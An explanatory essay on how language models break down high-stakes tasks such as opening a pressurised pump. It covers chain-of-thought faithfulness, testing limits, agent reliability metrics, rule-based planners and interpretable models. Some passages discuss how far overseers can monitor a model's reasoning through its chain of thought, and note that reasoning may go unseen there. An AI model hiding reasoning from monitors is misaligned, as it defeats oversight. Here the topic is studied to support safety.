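# Checking how language models break down tasks where errors are costly

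## What does it mean for a language model to break down a task?

Task decomposition means splitting a task into smaller steps, with an order and dependencies between them. A crew opening a pump for repair stops the pump, closes the valves on either side, drains the casing, confirms that no pressure is left inside, and only then unbolts the casing. The order matters because each step relies on earlier ones. Draining the casing, for instance, does little good while an open valve still feeds the pump.

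Engineers used to write such sequences by hand, or write the rules from which a planning program derived them. Now people also ask language models for them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, lists software engineering, healthcare, customer service and autonomous driving as fields where systems built on language models already choose and order actions, some of which nobody can undo. A model can produce a clear, sensible-looking list of steps without revealing how it arrived at them.

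### How a model produces a step

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers run the network over enormous amounts of text and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Further training on instructions, ratings and exercises adjusts the same weights. Nobody enters a rule about pumps at any stage. Whatever the network has learned about pumps is spread across the weights in a form that no engineer designed.

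To produce one token, the network turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the lists and sends the results, called activations, to the next. The last layer yields a probability for every possible token. A program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a single pass involves billions of computations and thousands of internal vectors. This numerical processing is the model's internal computation.

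Many models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Information in the network flows from earlier layers to later ones, so a model can get a late layer's result back to an early layer only by writing a token and reading it in again. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) therefore describes the chain of thought as a working memory. The paper adds that some of the relevant reasoning may never appear there, because the model still produces each token in a pass through the network that nobody can read.

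An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The program gives the model tools, such as a web search, a database query or a command to a valve. When the model's output contains a tool call in the right format, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. An error in the model's output can therefore cause a wrong action.

### From prompts to agents

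Early methods used the prompt, the text that a user supplies, to get models to break down tasks. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt contains a few worked examples with their intermediate steps, and the model continues in the same style. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that this often failed on problems harder than the examples. They instead used one prompt to get a list of easier subproblems, then had the model solve these in order, adding each answer to the next prompt. They tested this on SCAN, a benchmark in which models translate commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. On the part of SCAN that tests longer sequences, accuracy rose from 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting to 99.7% with least-to-most prompting.

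In one of the 13 failures the method left there, the model correctly translated "run around right" as a turn and a run, repeated four times. It then had to do all that three times, but wrote nine repetitions instead of twelve. Because the steps are written out, a reader can see which one went wrong, but not why the model wrote nine.

More variants appeared within the year. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, lists "decomposed prompting", which sends subproblems to a library of specialised prompts, and "successive prompting", which produces one subproblem at a time based on earlier answers. In a simpler design, plan-then-execute, the model writes the whole list of steps at the start, and a program or a second model carries them out. The drawback of fixing every step in advance, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), is that in many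 real problems the next step depends on the result of the previous one. In the pump job, for example, the remaining steps change if a valve will not close.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) interleaves reasoning and action. An ordinary agent picks its next action from a set A, based on everything it has observed and done so far. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An item from L, called a "thought", has no effect on the outside world and brings back no observation, but it is added to the context and so influences later thoughts and actions. In a text-based household game, ReAct beat agents trained by imitation and reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points. On questions that need several Wikipedia passages, it did slightly worse than plain chain of thought (27.4% against 29.4%).

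Yao and colleagues also read 200 of the transcripts from those questions. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with chain of thought and none with ReAct. ReAct more often failed through bad reasoning steps, such as repeating itself in a loop. Even when the answer was correct, 14% of the chain-of-thought transcripts and 6% of the ReAct ones contained invented facts or reasoning.

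Splitting a task also has drawbacks. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025) had a model split problems repeatedly, mark which subproblems needed the answers to others, and merge the solutions. When the task was to join up letters from a list of words, splitting began to help only once the list reached a length somewhere between 20 and 50 words. Errors in a subproblem often carried over into the merged answer. To save space, the method also shows the model each subproblem without the history of the larger task, so each subproblem's description has to include every fact that matters. For example, an instruction to open a casing would not mention pressure unless the model had included it when splitting the task.

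Reasoning models now break down tasks without being prompted to. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed, and the models write long chains of thought and divide up their work. The research group METR measures the resulting capability as a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. That success rate is useful as a research measure, but no plant would accept it for work on a pressurised pump. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities models need for AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The models' judgment lags behind, and when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time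 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### The missing pressure check

Suppose a process plant gives its maintenance staff an assistant built on such a model. A fitter asks how to open a pump to replace a seal, and the assistant writes:

1. Stop the pump.
2. Close the suction valve and the discharge valve.
3. Drain the casing.
4. Unbolt and open the casing.

The list is fluent and every step in it belongs there. Between draining and unbolting, though, someone has to confirm that the pressure is zero, and that step is missing. In the United States it is a legal requirement. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, a rule of the federal workplace safety regulator, sets out a sequence: shut down, isolate, attach locks or tags, relieve stored energy, and verify the isolation before starting work. (The example leaves out the locks and tags to stay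 short.)

Something similar happened without any AI in April 2004, at the Ciniza refinery in New Mexico. *Oil Refinery Fire and Explosion* (2005), a case study by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, describes how an operator set the wrench on a pump's suction valve at right angles to the pipe, which staff took to mean "closed", and put his lock and tag on it. The wrench's collar was on the wrong way round, and the valve was open. He then disconnected a vent hose to check for pressure. The vent line was plugged, so liquid ran out for only a few seconds, and the crew believed the pump was depressurised. When they separated the casing, flammable liquid burst out at about 150 pounds per square inch and caught fire. Six employees suffered injuries, and the damage came to more than $13 million. The refinery had no procedure for verifying that a pump was isolated, depressurised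 and drained. The crew did check for pressure, but with a test that a blocked line could defeat, so a good plan has to name a check that works, not just mention pressure.

### Computation, breakdown and plan

The assistant's answer to the fitter involves three different things. The internal computation is the series of passes through the network that produced the tokens. The written breakdown is the four lines on the screen and any chain of thought before them. The plan is the sequence of actions handed over for execution, either to a fitter or as commands to motorised valves.

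When the assistant only gives advice, the breakdown and the plan consist of the same words, so it is easy to treat them as one. An agent's breakdown and plan can differ, for example when its chain of thought contains "close both valves" but its tool calls close only one. In ReAct's notation, the breakdown consists of thoughts from L, the plan consists of actions from A, and the internal computation is whatever turns the context into thoughts or actions.

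Technical papers often conflate the breakdown a model writes with the computation behind its answer. Zhou and colleagues call chain-of-thought prompting "fully interpretable". *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), which uses a ReAct agent for questions about industrial 3D printing, credits the visible reasoning with "providing transparency into the mechanisms used to construct the final answer". Yao and colleagues describe chain of thought as a "static black box", partly because the model generates its thoughts from its own internal representations, but they also list as a strength of ReAct that people can inspect the traces to understand the basis of a decision. Visible reasoning lets a reader check the facts and logic in it, but the claim that it also shows the mechanism needs separate evidence.

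So there are separate questions to ask about the assistant's answer:

| Question | What an inspector compares | In the pump example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the plan correct? | The plan with the plant and its rules | Is it safe to unbolt the casing after these steps? |
| Is the breakdown faithful? | The written text with the internal computation | Did the stated reasons actually produce the list? |
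| Is each step traceable? | Each step with a requirement, rule or piece of evidence | Which rule calls for closing both valves? |

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The assistant might list every step correctly and explain the pressure check by the hot, flammable liquid in the pump, when it would have written the same list for cold water. That plan is correct, but its explanation is unfaithful. Or the chain of thought might contain the sentence "draining removes the pressure, so no check is needed", and that might be exactly what led the assistant to omit the check. The chain of thought is then faithful, but the plan still puts the fitter in danger. A plan can also be traceable but incomplete. Each of the four steps in the faulty list can carry a correct reference to the OSHA rule, and those references won't reveal that a step is missing. Someone can find the gap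 only by starting from the rule and looking for a step to match each of its requirements.

### What the reader cannot tell

Only a fitter who already knows the procedure will notice that the check is missing, because the four listed steps look reasonable. Even that fitter can't tell from the list why it is missing. The manuals in the training data may have tended to skip the check. The network may have treated it as part of draining, or dropped it because the fitter asked for a short answer. A maintenance log in the context may have recorded the pump as already depressurised. The omission may also have been chance, and the next run would include the check.

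These causes call for different remedies. If the cause was chance, running the request several times and comparing the lists may expose it. If it was the log, someone has to correct the log. An omission learned in training is likely to recur for every similar pump, so repeating the request will only make the faulty list look more trustworthy. If the fitter asks the assistant for its reason, the same process generates the answer, which may not match what happened the first time. A chain of thought, where the fitter can see one, is better evidence, because the model wrote it before the list and the list depended on it. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which tests how well an observer can judge a model's behaviour from such text, found leading models "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable". Measuring how closely the text matches the computation takes experiments that a fitter at the pump cannot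 run.

### Where one wrong step is costly

How a language model breaks down a task matters in high-reliability domains such as aviation, nuclear power and medicine, where failures have severe consequences and operators have to show that they are rare. It matters little for a recipe or a holiday itinerary. Much of the process industry faces the same demands as high-reliability domains, and maintenance is one of its weak points. CSB's *Key Lessons for Preventing Incidents When Preparing Process Equipment for Maintenance* (2017) reports that 37% of the incidents the board had investigated happened just before, during or just after maintenance, with 86 deaths and 410 injuries.

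The step that goes wrong can be small. According to EHS Today, workers at ExxonMobil's Baton Rouge refinery were removing a faulty gearbox from a valve in November 2016 so they could bring a spare pump into service. The valve came apart and released 2,000 pounds of isobutane, a flammable gas. A welding machine about 70 feet away ignited the cloud, and the fire seriously injured four people.

The Delaware City refinery fire of November 2015, described in the CSB's 2017 bulletin, is even closer to the assistant's case because it involved an improvised list of steps. A leaking valve had forced the operators to isolate more equipment than they had planned. One of them found no written procedure for the larger job, so he and a colleague worked out their own steps. The night operator then took over, working from a handwritten list. The list relied on a single closed valve to hold back a pressurised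 column, and that valve leaked too. When he opened a drain to let out what he took to be water, hydrocarbons also came out and ignited, burning his face, neck and wrist. The CSB points out that preparing equipment for maintenance is often non-routine work that existing procedures do not cover. A plant would most want a language model to write the steps for such jobs, but it has no approved list to compare them with.

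## Why is testing alone not enough where errors are costly?

A model's opacity matters in some fields because they need failure rates far lower than any practical amount of testing can demonstrate. If a plant could test the maintenance assistant until it knew that dangerous lists were rare enough, nobody would need to see how the model produces its lists. Engineers have long judged products this way through life testing, in which they run copies of a product under working conditions and count the failures without looking inside.

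### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the assistant writes lists for n different jobs and inspectors find all of them safe. Let p be the chance that any one list is dangerous. If the lists are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The record cannot show that p is zero, but it makes large values of p implausible. Statisticians commonly rule out every p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

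(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The assistant needs about 30,000 clean runs to bring the 95% upper limit on its failure rate down to 1 in 10,000. If one of the lists turns out to be dangerous, it needs about 47,000 runs.

Civil aviation has a much stricter standard of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the standard would take about three times that long without a failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli analyzed a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would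 take an average of 114 years to appear.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief about the failure rate and update it on the evidence. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a chance of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. The chance that it will run for as long again without failing is therefore only one half, even after a billion hours.

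Fixing faults as they turn up does not shorten testing enough. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Testing finds the frequent faults early, so the ones that remain are rare and take longer and longer to find.

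Butler and Finelli allowed one exception: testing can establish even very low failure rates if a system receives inputs rarely and each test runs quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, testing to their aviation target would take 16 days. A maintenance assistant would also receive inputs rarely, since a plant opens few pumps, and a computer can generate 30,000 lists quickly. But someone also has to decide whether each list is safe, and Butler and Finelli warned that this often takes longer than running the program. At ten minutes a list, checking 30,000 lists would take one engineer almost three years of full-time work.

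### Where language models strain the assumptions

The 3/n limit holds only if the runs are independent, the test jobs resemble the real ones, the inspectors judge every list correctly, and the system stays the same. All four conditions are hard to meet with language models.

Repeated runs of one task give much less evidence about other tasks than runs of different tasks would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a plant tests its assistant on 100 jobs, 300 times each, and sees no failures. It has 30,000 results, but if the outcome depends mostly on the job, they are closer to 100 independent trials. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is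 then about 3%, not 1 in 10,000.

The test jobs also have to represent real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability always belongs to a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to carry a figure over from one environment to another. For language models, METR (2026) put the length of task they can manage 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use than for software work. High test scores don't guarantee good results at work either. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, even though two of them top Epoch's index of model capabilities. A plant's test set is also least likely to include unusual jobs, which are the ones the plant most wants help with.

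The system being tested rarely stays the same for long. METR's list of the OpenAI models it measured covers five models in about eight months, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in April 2026. If a plant switches to a new model every three months, it has to collect and judge about 330 clean runs a day to reach 30,000 before the next switch. Outside testers may not have the version that customers later use. METR (2026) published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but its observations dated from 23 September and concerned a snapshot that another METR report calls "Model 3 Early".

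The count must start again with a newer model, even though that model is usually more capable. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how dangerous that fault might be. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a repair was to run the program for a long time without a failure. Retraining a language model can change the weights behind every list it writes, whereas a repair to ordinary software may change only a few lines.

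### Joining tests to knowledge of the design

Aircraft do get certified, so engineers must have a source of confidence other than testing. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes it as a near-complete understanding of how the system works, what could go wrong and how the design prevents it. Engineers set this out in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The top-level claim might be "no one will open a pump under pressure". Narrower claims support it, and each rests on further claims or on evidence from analysis, tests or operation.

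Testing supports longer predictions when engineers also know the design. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers have examined a system and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, n hours without a failure support a prediction of about 10n more. Without that confidence, n hours give only an even chance of another n without a failure. The engineers also don't need to cover the whole billion hours on the first day. If the first few aircraft will fly 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing can be enough to begin, and the experience of that year then supports the next.

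No one can yet supply this prior confidence for a language model. Developers shape its behaviour through training and experiment, so they have no design document from which to argue that the pressure check will always appear. Littlewood and Strigini show that to believe in a median of a million hours to failure after only a thousand hours of testing, an observer essentially has to believe it before the test starts.

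Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend trusting the model as little as possible and guarding it with simpler systems, an arrangement known as defence in depth. The plant might add a short conventional program that rejects any list in which unbolting comes before a verified pressure reading. If the model omits the reading once in 100 lists, and the program misses such an omission once in 10,000, a bad list gets through about once in a million. Most of the evidence for safety then has to come from checking the program, which engineers can read line by line.

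The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. If the model errs because of a mistaken maintenance log and the program accepts the same log, both fail together. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Combining the versions improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if they had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. Guards are also a problem when they need AI themselves, as in a self-driving car that has to recognise other vehicles. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that designers must then also work on making the AI component more trustworthy, and they treat guarding the component and improving it as two ends of a spectrum.

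### Human experts are opaque too

Plants let fitters open pumps even though nobody can trace the brain activity that leads a fitter to check the pressure, so some people think it is unfair to demand transparency from a model. But people are not especially reliable either. In a March post on the statistics of its measurements, METR (2026) mentions research suggesting that people fail at even trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts. A fitter with that error rate would almost never complete 30,000 jobs without a mistake. Plants already guard against such mistakes with locks, tags, written procedures and second checks, which are a form of defence in depth.

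People do have a long track record, though. Bloomfield and Rushby put the rate of fatal accidents on US roads at a little over 10 per billion miles, or roughly one in three million hours at 30 miles per hour. That rate is based on enormous distances driven, and it is a fair guide to next year because next year's drivers will be much like this year's. A model that a plant replaces after three months never builds up such a record. Human mistakes also vary from person to person, so a thousand fitters are unlikely to all forget the same check on a pump, whereas a thousand plants using the same model could all receive the same faulty list.

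The comparison with people matters more where people perform poorly. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, writing that surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients. Showing that a system fails less than once in 100 attempts takes only about 300 trials without a failure, which many organisations could manage. Rejecting a useful tool also does harm, and Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, count both unwarranted rejection and over-reliance among the risks of using language models in safety-critical engineering. But the public may not accept a system that is only as safe as people. Bloomfield and Rushby quote a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that self-driving cars ten times safer than human drivers would be "nowhere near good enough".

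### How researchers measure agent reliability

Most benchmarks report the share of tasks that an agent completes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that this hides what an operator needs to know. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for a general assistant, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier reviewers had found errors in the other 24.

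Consistency measures whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and gave the agent a score of (2s − 1)² for each task, where s is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the measure is deliberately separate from accuracy. All the models scored low, even though the researchers had turned off random token selection wherever a model allowed it. Small rounding differences and varying server loads can still change an output. From run to run, the agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order. That is a serious fault in work on a pump, because the casing must be drained before it is unbolted.

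To measure robustness, the researchers compared each agent's accuracy before and after changing the conditions. Most models' accuracy held up well when tools failed or data arrived in a different format. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reduced accuracy more, and some models were much more sensitive to it than others. Two fitters who describe the same job in different words might therefore get lists of different quality.

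Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it gives 80% confidence. An agent that succeeds on about 80% of all tasks could therefore be well calibrated by giving 80% confidence every time, but this wouldn't help a supervisor decide which lists to check. The supervisor needs the agent to have discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

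When Rabanser and colleagues combined the three measures, they found only small gains in reliability over 24 months, while accuracy rose much faster. They left safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score well. Recent models broke the safety rules markedly less often, although another language model judged the violations. These tests can show that an agent is erratic, but they are too small to show that its failures are rare. Even a perfect score on 26 independent tasks would only put an upper limit of about 11% on the failure rate.

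### From 50% to 99.99%

METR's time horizons usually refer to a 50% success rate. A plant that needs 99.99% would want to know the length of task at which a model reaches that level, and METR does have a formula for horizons at other success rates. It fits a curve to each model's results, with h as the 50% horizon and β as a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at success rate p is then

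h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

In March, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model on this measure, at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at little more than one hour. Extending the same curve to 99.99% gives a few thousandths of a second, which is meaningless as a task length. The result is also unstable. The model had occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR counted all the model's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to just over 2 hours. Extending the curve from those figures gives a 99.99% horizon of about two seconds, hundreds of times longer than before.

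The curve is least trustworthy for short tasks, which is where a 99.99% horizon would lie. It rests on the assumption that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems without this assumption and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. A model may therefore be only slightly more reliable on each three-minute piece of a half-hour job than on the whole job.

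METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% horizon, but a growth rate doesn't show how long they are today. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of the tasks. By the 3/n rule, measuring a 99.99% horizon would take about 30,000 tasks for each range, while METR's whole suite had about 230 in March.

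## What can an inspector check in a rule-based pipeline?

Engineers can argue from a system's design only if someone has written the design down. In a rule-based pipeline, people write the rules for breaking down a task and a program applies them. An inspector can read the rules before the program runs and see afterwards which rule produced each step.

### The pump job as a set of rules

Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning resembles the way plants write procedures. An action is a step that someone can carry out directly, such as draining a casing. A larger task, such as opening a pump, needs a method, which is a named rule for splitting it into subtasks. The method also has preconditions, facts that must hold before the planner may use it. For the pump, an engineer might write one method and, among others, these three actions:

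```
METHOD open-1, for the task "open the pump"
  use if:    the pump has a suction valve and a discharge valve
  subtasks:  stop the pump, close both valves, drain the casing,
             confirm zero pressure, unbolt the casing (in this order)

ACTION drain the casing
  needs:     pump stopped, both valves closed
  result:    casing drained

ACTION confirm zero pressure
  needs:     casing drained
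  result:    pressure confirmed as zero

ACTION unbolt the casing
  needs:     pressure confirmed as zero
  result:    casing open
```

The planner starts with the task "open the pump" and a description of the current state, in which the pump is running and both valves are open. It finds the method open-1, confirms that the pump has both valves, and replaces the task with the method's five subtasks. It then goes through them in order, updating the state after each one. Stopping the pump and closing the valves satisfy the two preconditions for draining. Draining then allows the pressure check, which in turn allows the unbolting. If a precondition fails, the planner goes back and tries another method. If it has no other method, it reports that it found no plan.

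Classical planning uses no methods. The engineer supplies the actions, the starting state and a goal, and the planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. Researchers usually write these inputs in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file defines the types of objects, their possible relationships and the available actions, while a task file lists the actual objects, the starting state and the goal (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*). For the pump, the goal is an open casing. Only unbolting achieves this, and unbolting requires confirmed zero pressure. Only the check provides that confirmation, and the check requires a drained casing. Reasoning backwards from the goal in this way leads to the same steps as open-1, although nobody has written the sequence down. Many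 planners search forwards from the starting state instead, but they must satisfy the same preconditions.

If the engineer had written "casing drained" as the only precondition for unbolting, the rules would not require the classical planner to include the pressure check, and it could return the same faulty list as the maintenance assistant. With fixed settings, it would do so for every pump of this type. The HTN planner would still include the check, because open-1 lists it. With either planner, an inspector can trace an omission to a particular line of the rules.

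### MYCIN's answers to "why" and "how"

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on infections. It started from a goal, such as identifying a bacterium, tried the rules that could achieve it, and asked the doctor for facts that it could not derive. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital.

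When the doctor types WHY, the program displays its current goal, finding the organism's category, and three facts it has already established about the organism's staining, shape and use of oxygen. It then prints Rule 37. Under this rule, those facts are "strongly suggestive evidence" (weight 0.8) that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria, provided the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. If the doctor types WHY again, the program shows a higher-level rule, Rule 3, which uses the category to find the organism's identity. If the doctor types HOW, the program shows the evidence for the facts it has established. For the use of oxygen it cites Rule 27, and for the stain it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

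The program takes these answers from a history tree, a record it builds during the consultation. Each entry contains a goal, the rules that the program tried, and, where a rule failed, the condition that stopped it. The doctor can also find out why MYCIN did not reach some other conclusion. MYCIN looks up what it did, whereas a language model asked for its reasons generates new text. However, programmers wrote the explanation routines separately from the part that applies the rules, so changing one without the other could have made the explanations wrong.

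The history tree shows which rule MYCIN used, but not why the rule is true. According to *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, the rules condense underlying models of disease, and only those models can justify them. The pump rules have the same gap, since "pressure confirmed as zero" doesn't explain why the vent test that misled the crew at the Ciniza refinery is not enough.

### Searching for missing rules

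A program can also check written rules for gaps before anyone uses the system. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, describes a checker for ONCOCIN, which advised doctors at Stanford on cancer treatment. The checker gathers all the rules that set the same value, collects the conditions they mention, and lists every combination.

The rules for one drug's dose used three conditions: whether blood counts called for a lower dose, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. Each condition was either true or false, which gives eight combinations. The checker found one pair of rules that duplicated each other, another pair that gave different doses in the same situation, and two combinations with no rule. It drafted a missing rule and left the dose blank for an expert to fill in.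 While the team was building ONCOCIN, the checker repeatedly suggested rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes a similar program, CHECK, which also finds rules that depend on one another in a circle.

This kind of search can catch omissions that an inspector reading a finished list would miss. But it covers only the conditions that at least one rule mentions. If no pump rule mentions a leaking valve, the table has no row for one. The table also doubles with each added yes-or-no condition, so 20 conditions produce more than a million rows. Some rows are impossible, such as those for pregnant men, and an expert has to identify them.

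When an answer is wrong, an expert can follow the record to the rule responsible and correct it. Cases that do not use that rule stay the same. The repair can still fail if the rule has a duplicate, and Suwa and colleagues warn of trouble when someone revises only one copy. In programs that add up weighted evidence, as MYCIN did, a duplicate also makes the same evidence count twice.

### The cost of writing and maintaining rules

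Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, failed to write a conventional program to turn customers' requirements into complete specifications for its machines, so it used a rule-based program called XCON. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university teaching page, reports that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving an estimated $25 million a year. At that accuracy, between 1,600 and 4,000 of the orders would have been wrong. Readable rules make such errors easier to trace, but they don't by themselves make errors rare enough for work on a pressurised pump.

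XCON also became hard to maintain. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that it had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was increasingly difficult to change, so the company developed a new rule language and began writing a successor in it. According to *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor), large rule sets cause trouble partly because nobody has properly specified what each rule is for.

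Rules can also interact in ways that reviewing each one separately would not reveal. Suppose one of the plant's rules opens a small bypass line in frosty weather to keep idle pumps warm, and another isolates a pump by closing its two main valves. Each rule looks sensible, but on a cold morning the two together would feed warm liquid into a casing that a fitter is about to open. To find this fault, a reviewer has to consider the two rules together, and a set of 6,200 rules contains about 19 million pairs.

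Errors can also enter when the rules are written, and Suwa and colleagues list several ways this happens. The expert's knowledge may be incomplete or partly wrong, or a programmer who does not know the field may misunderstand it. The program will apply a wrong rule as written in every case that matches it. It may also apply correct rules to cases they were not meant for. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observe that programs of MYCIN's type often contain no statement of the limits of their knowledge.

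In the Delaware City case, an HTN planner with no method for the larger isolation job would have reported that it had no plan. This is safer than an improvised list, but the operators would still have needed a way to isolate the equipment. Even with a method, the planner could have returned a plan that satisfied every rule and still led to the fire if its description of the plant had recorded the leaking valve as fully closed.

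### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people give up on readable models too easily. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she objects to the common practice of building a second model to explain an opaque one. The second model cannot match the original everywhere, because then it could replace the original. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and the user may not know which cases those are. A model that people can read supplies its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes.

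Rudin argues that, contrary to the usual objection, readable models are often not significantly less accurate than others on structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and past offences. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpretable results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more.

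Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules did about as well as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest.

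Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

Rudin notes that COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and that it would probably be interpretable if published. Publishing a language model's weights, by contrast, does not make its computation readable. Her examples are also mostly predictions from a fixed set of features, while the maintenance assistant has to turn a request in ordinary words into a procedure for a particular plant. For many open-ended tasks like this, no interpretable model performs as well. Rudin had not yet met a high-stakes application that needed a fully opaque model, but her proposal would allow one where no transparent alternative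 exists. The choice therefore depends on how well the alternatives perform on the task.

### Planners against language models

Researchers can make this comparison directly for planning. Corrêa and colleagues created 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including stacking blocks, running an elevator and delivering packages. Some required plans of more than a thousand steps. The language models received the PDDL files and had one attempt at each task, without tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. A separate program checked every plan from the models and rejected invalid ones. The researchers then replaced all meaningful names in the files with random strings and ran the models again.

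| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (language model) | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 (language model) | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (language model) | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 (language model) | 20 | 0 |

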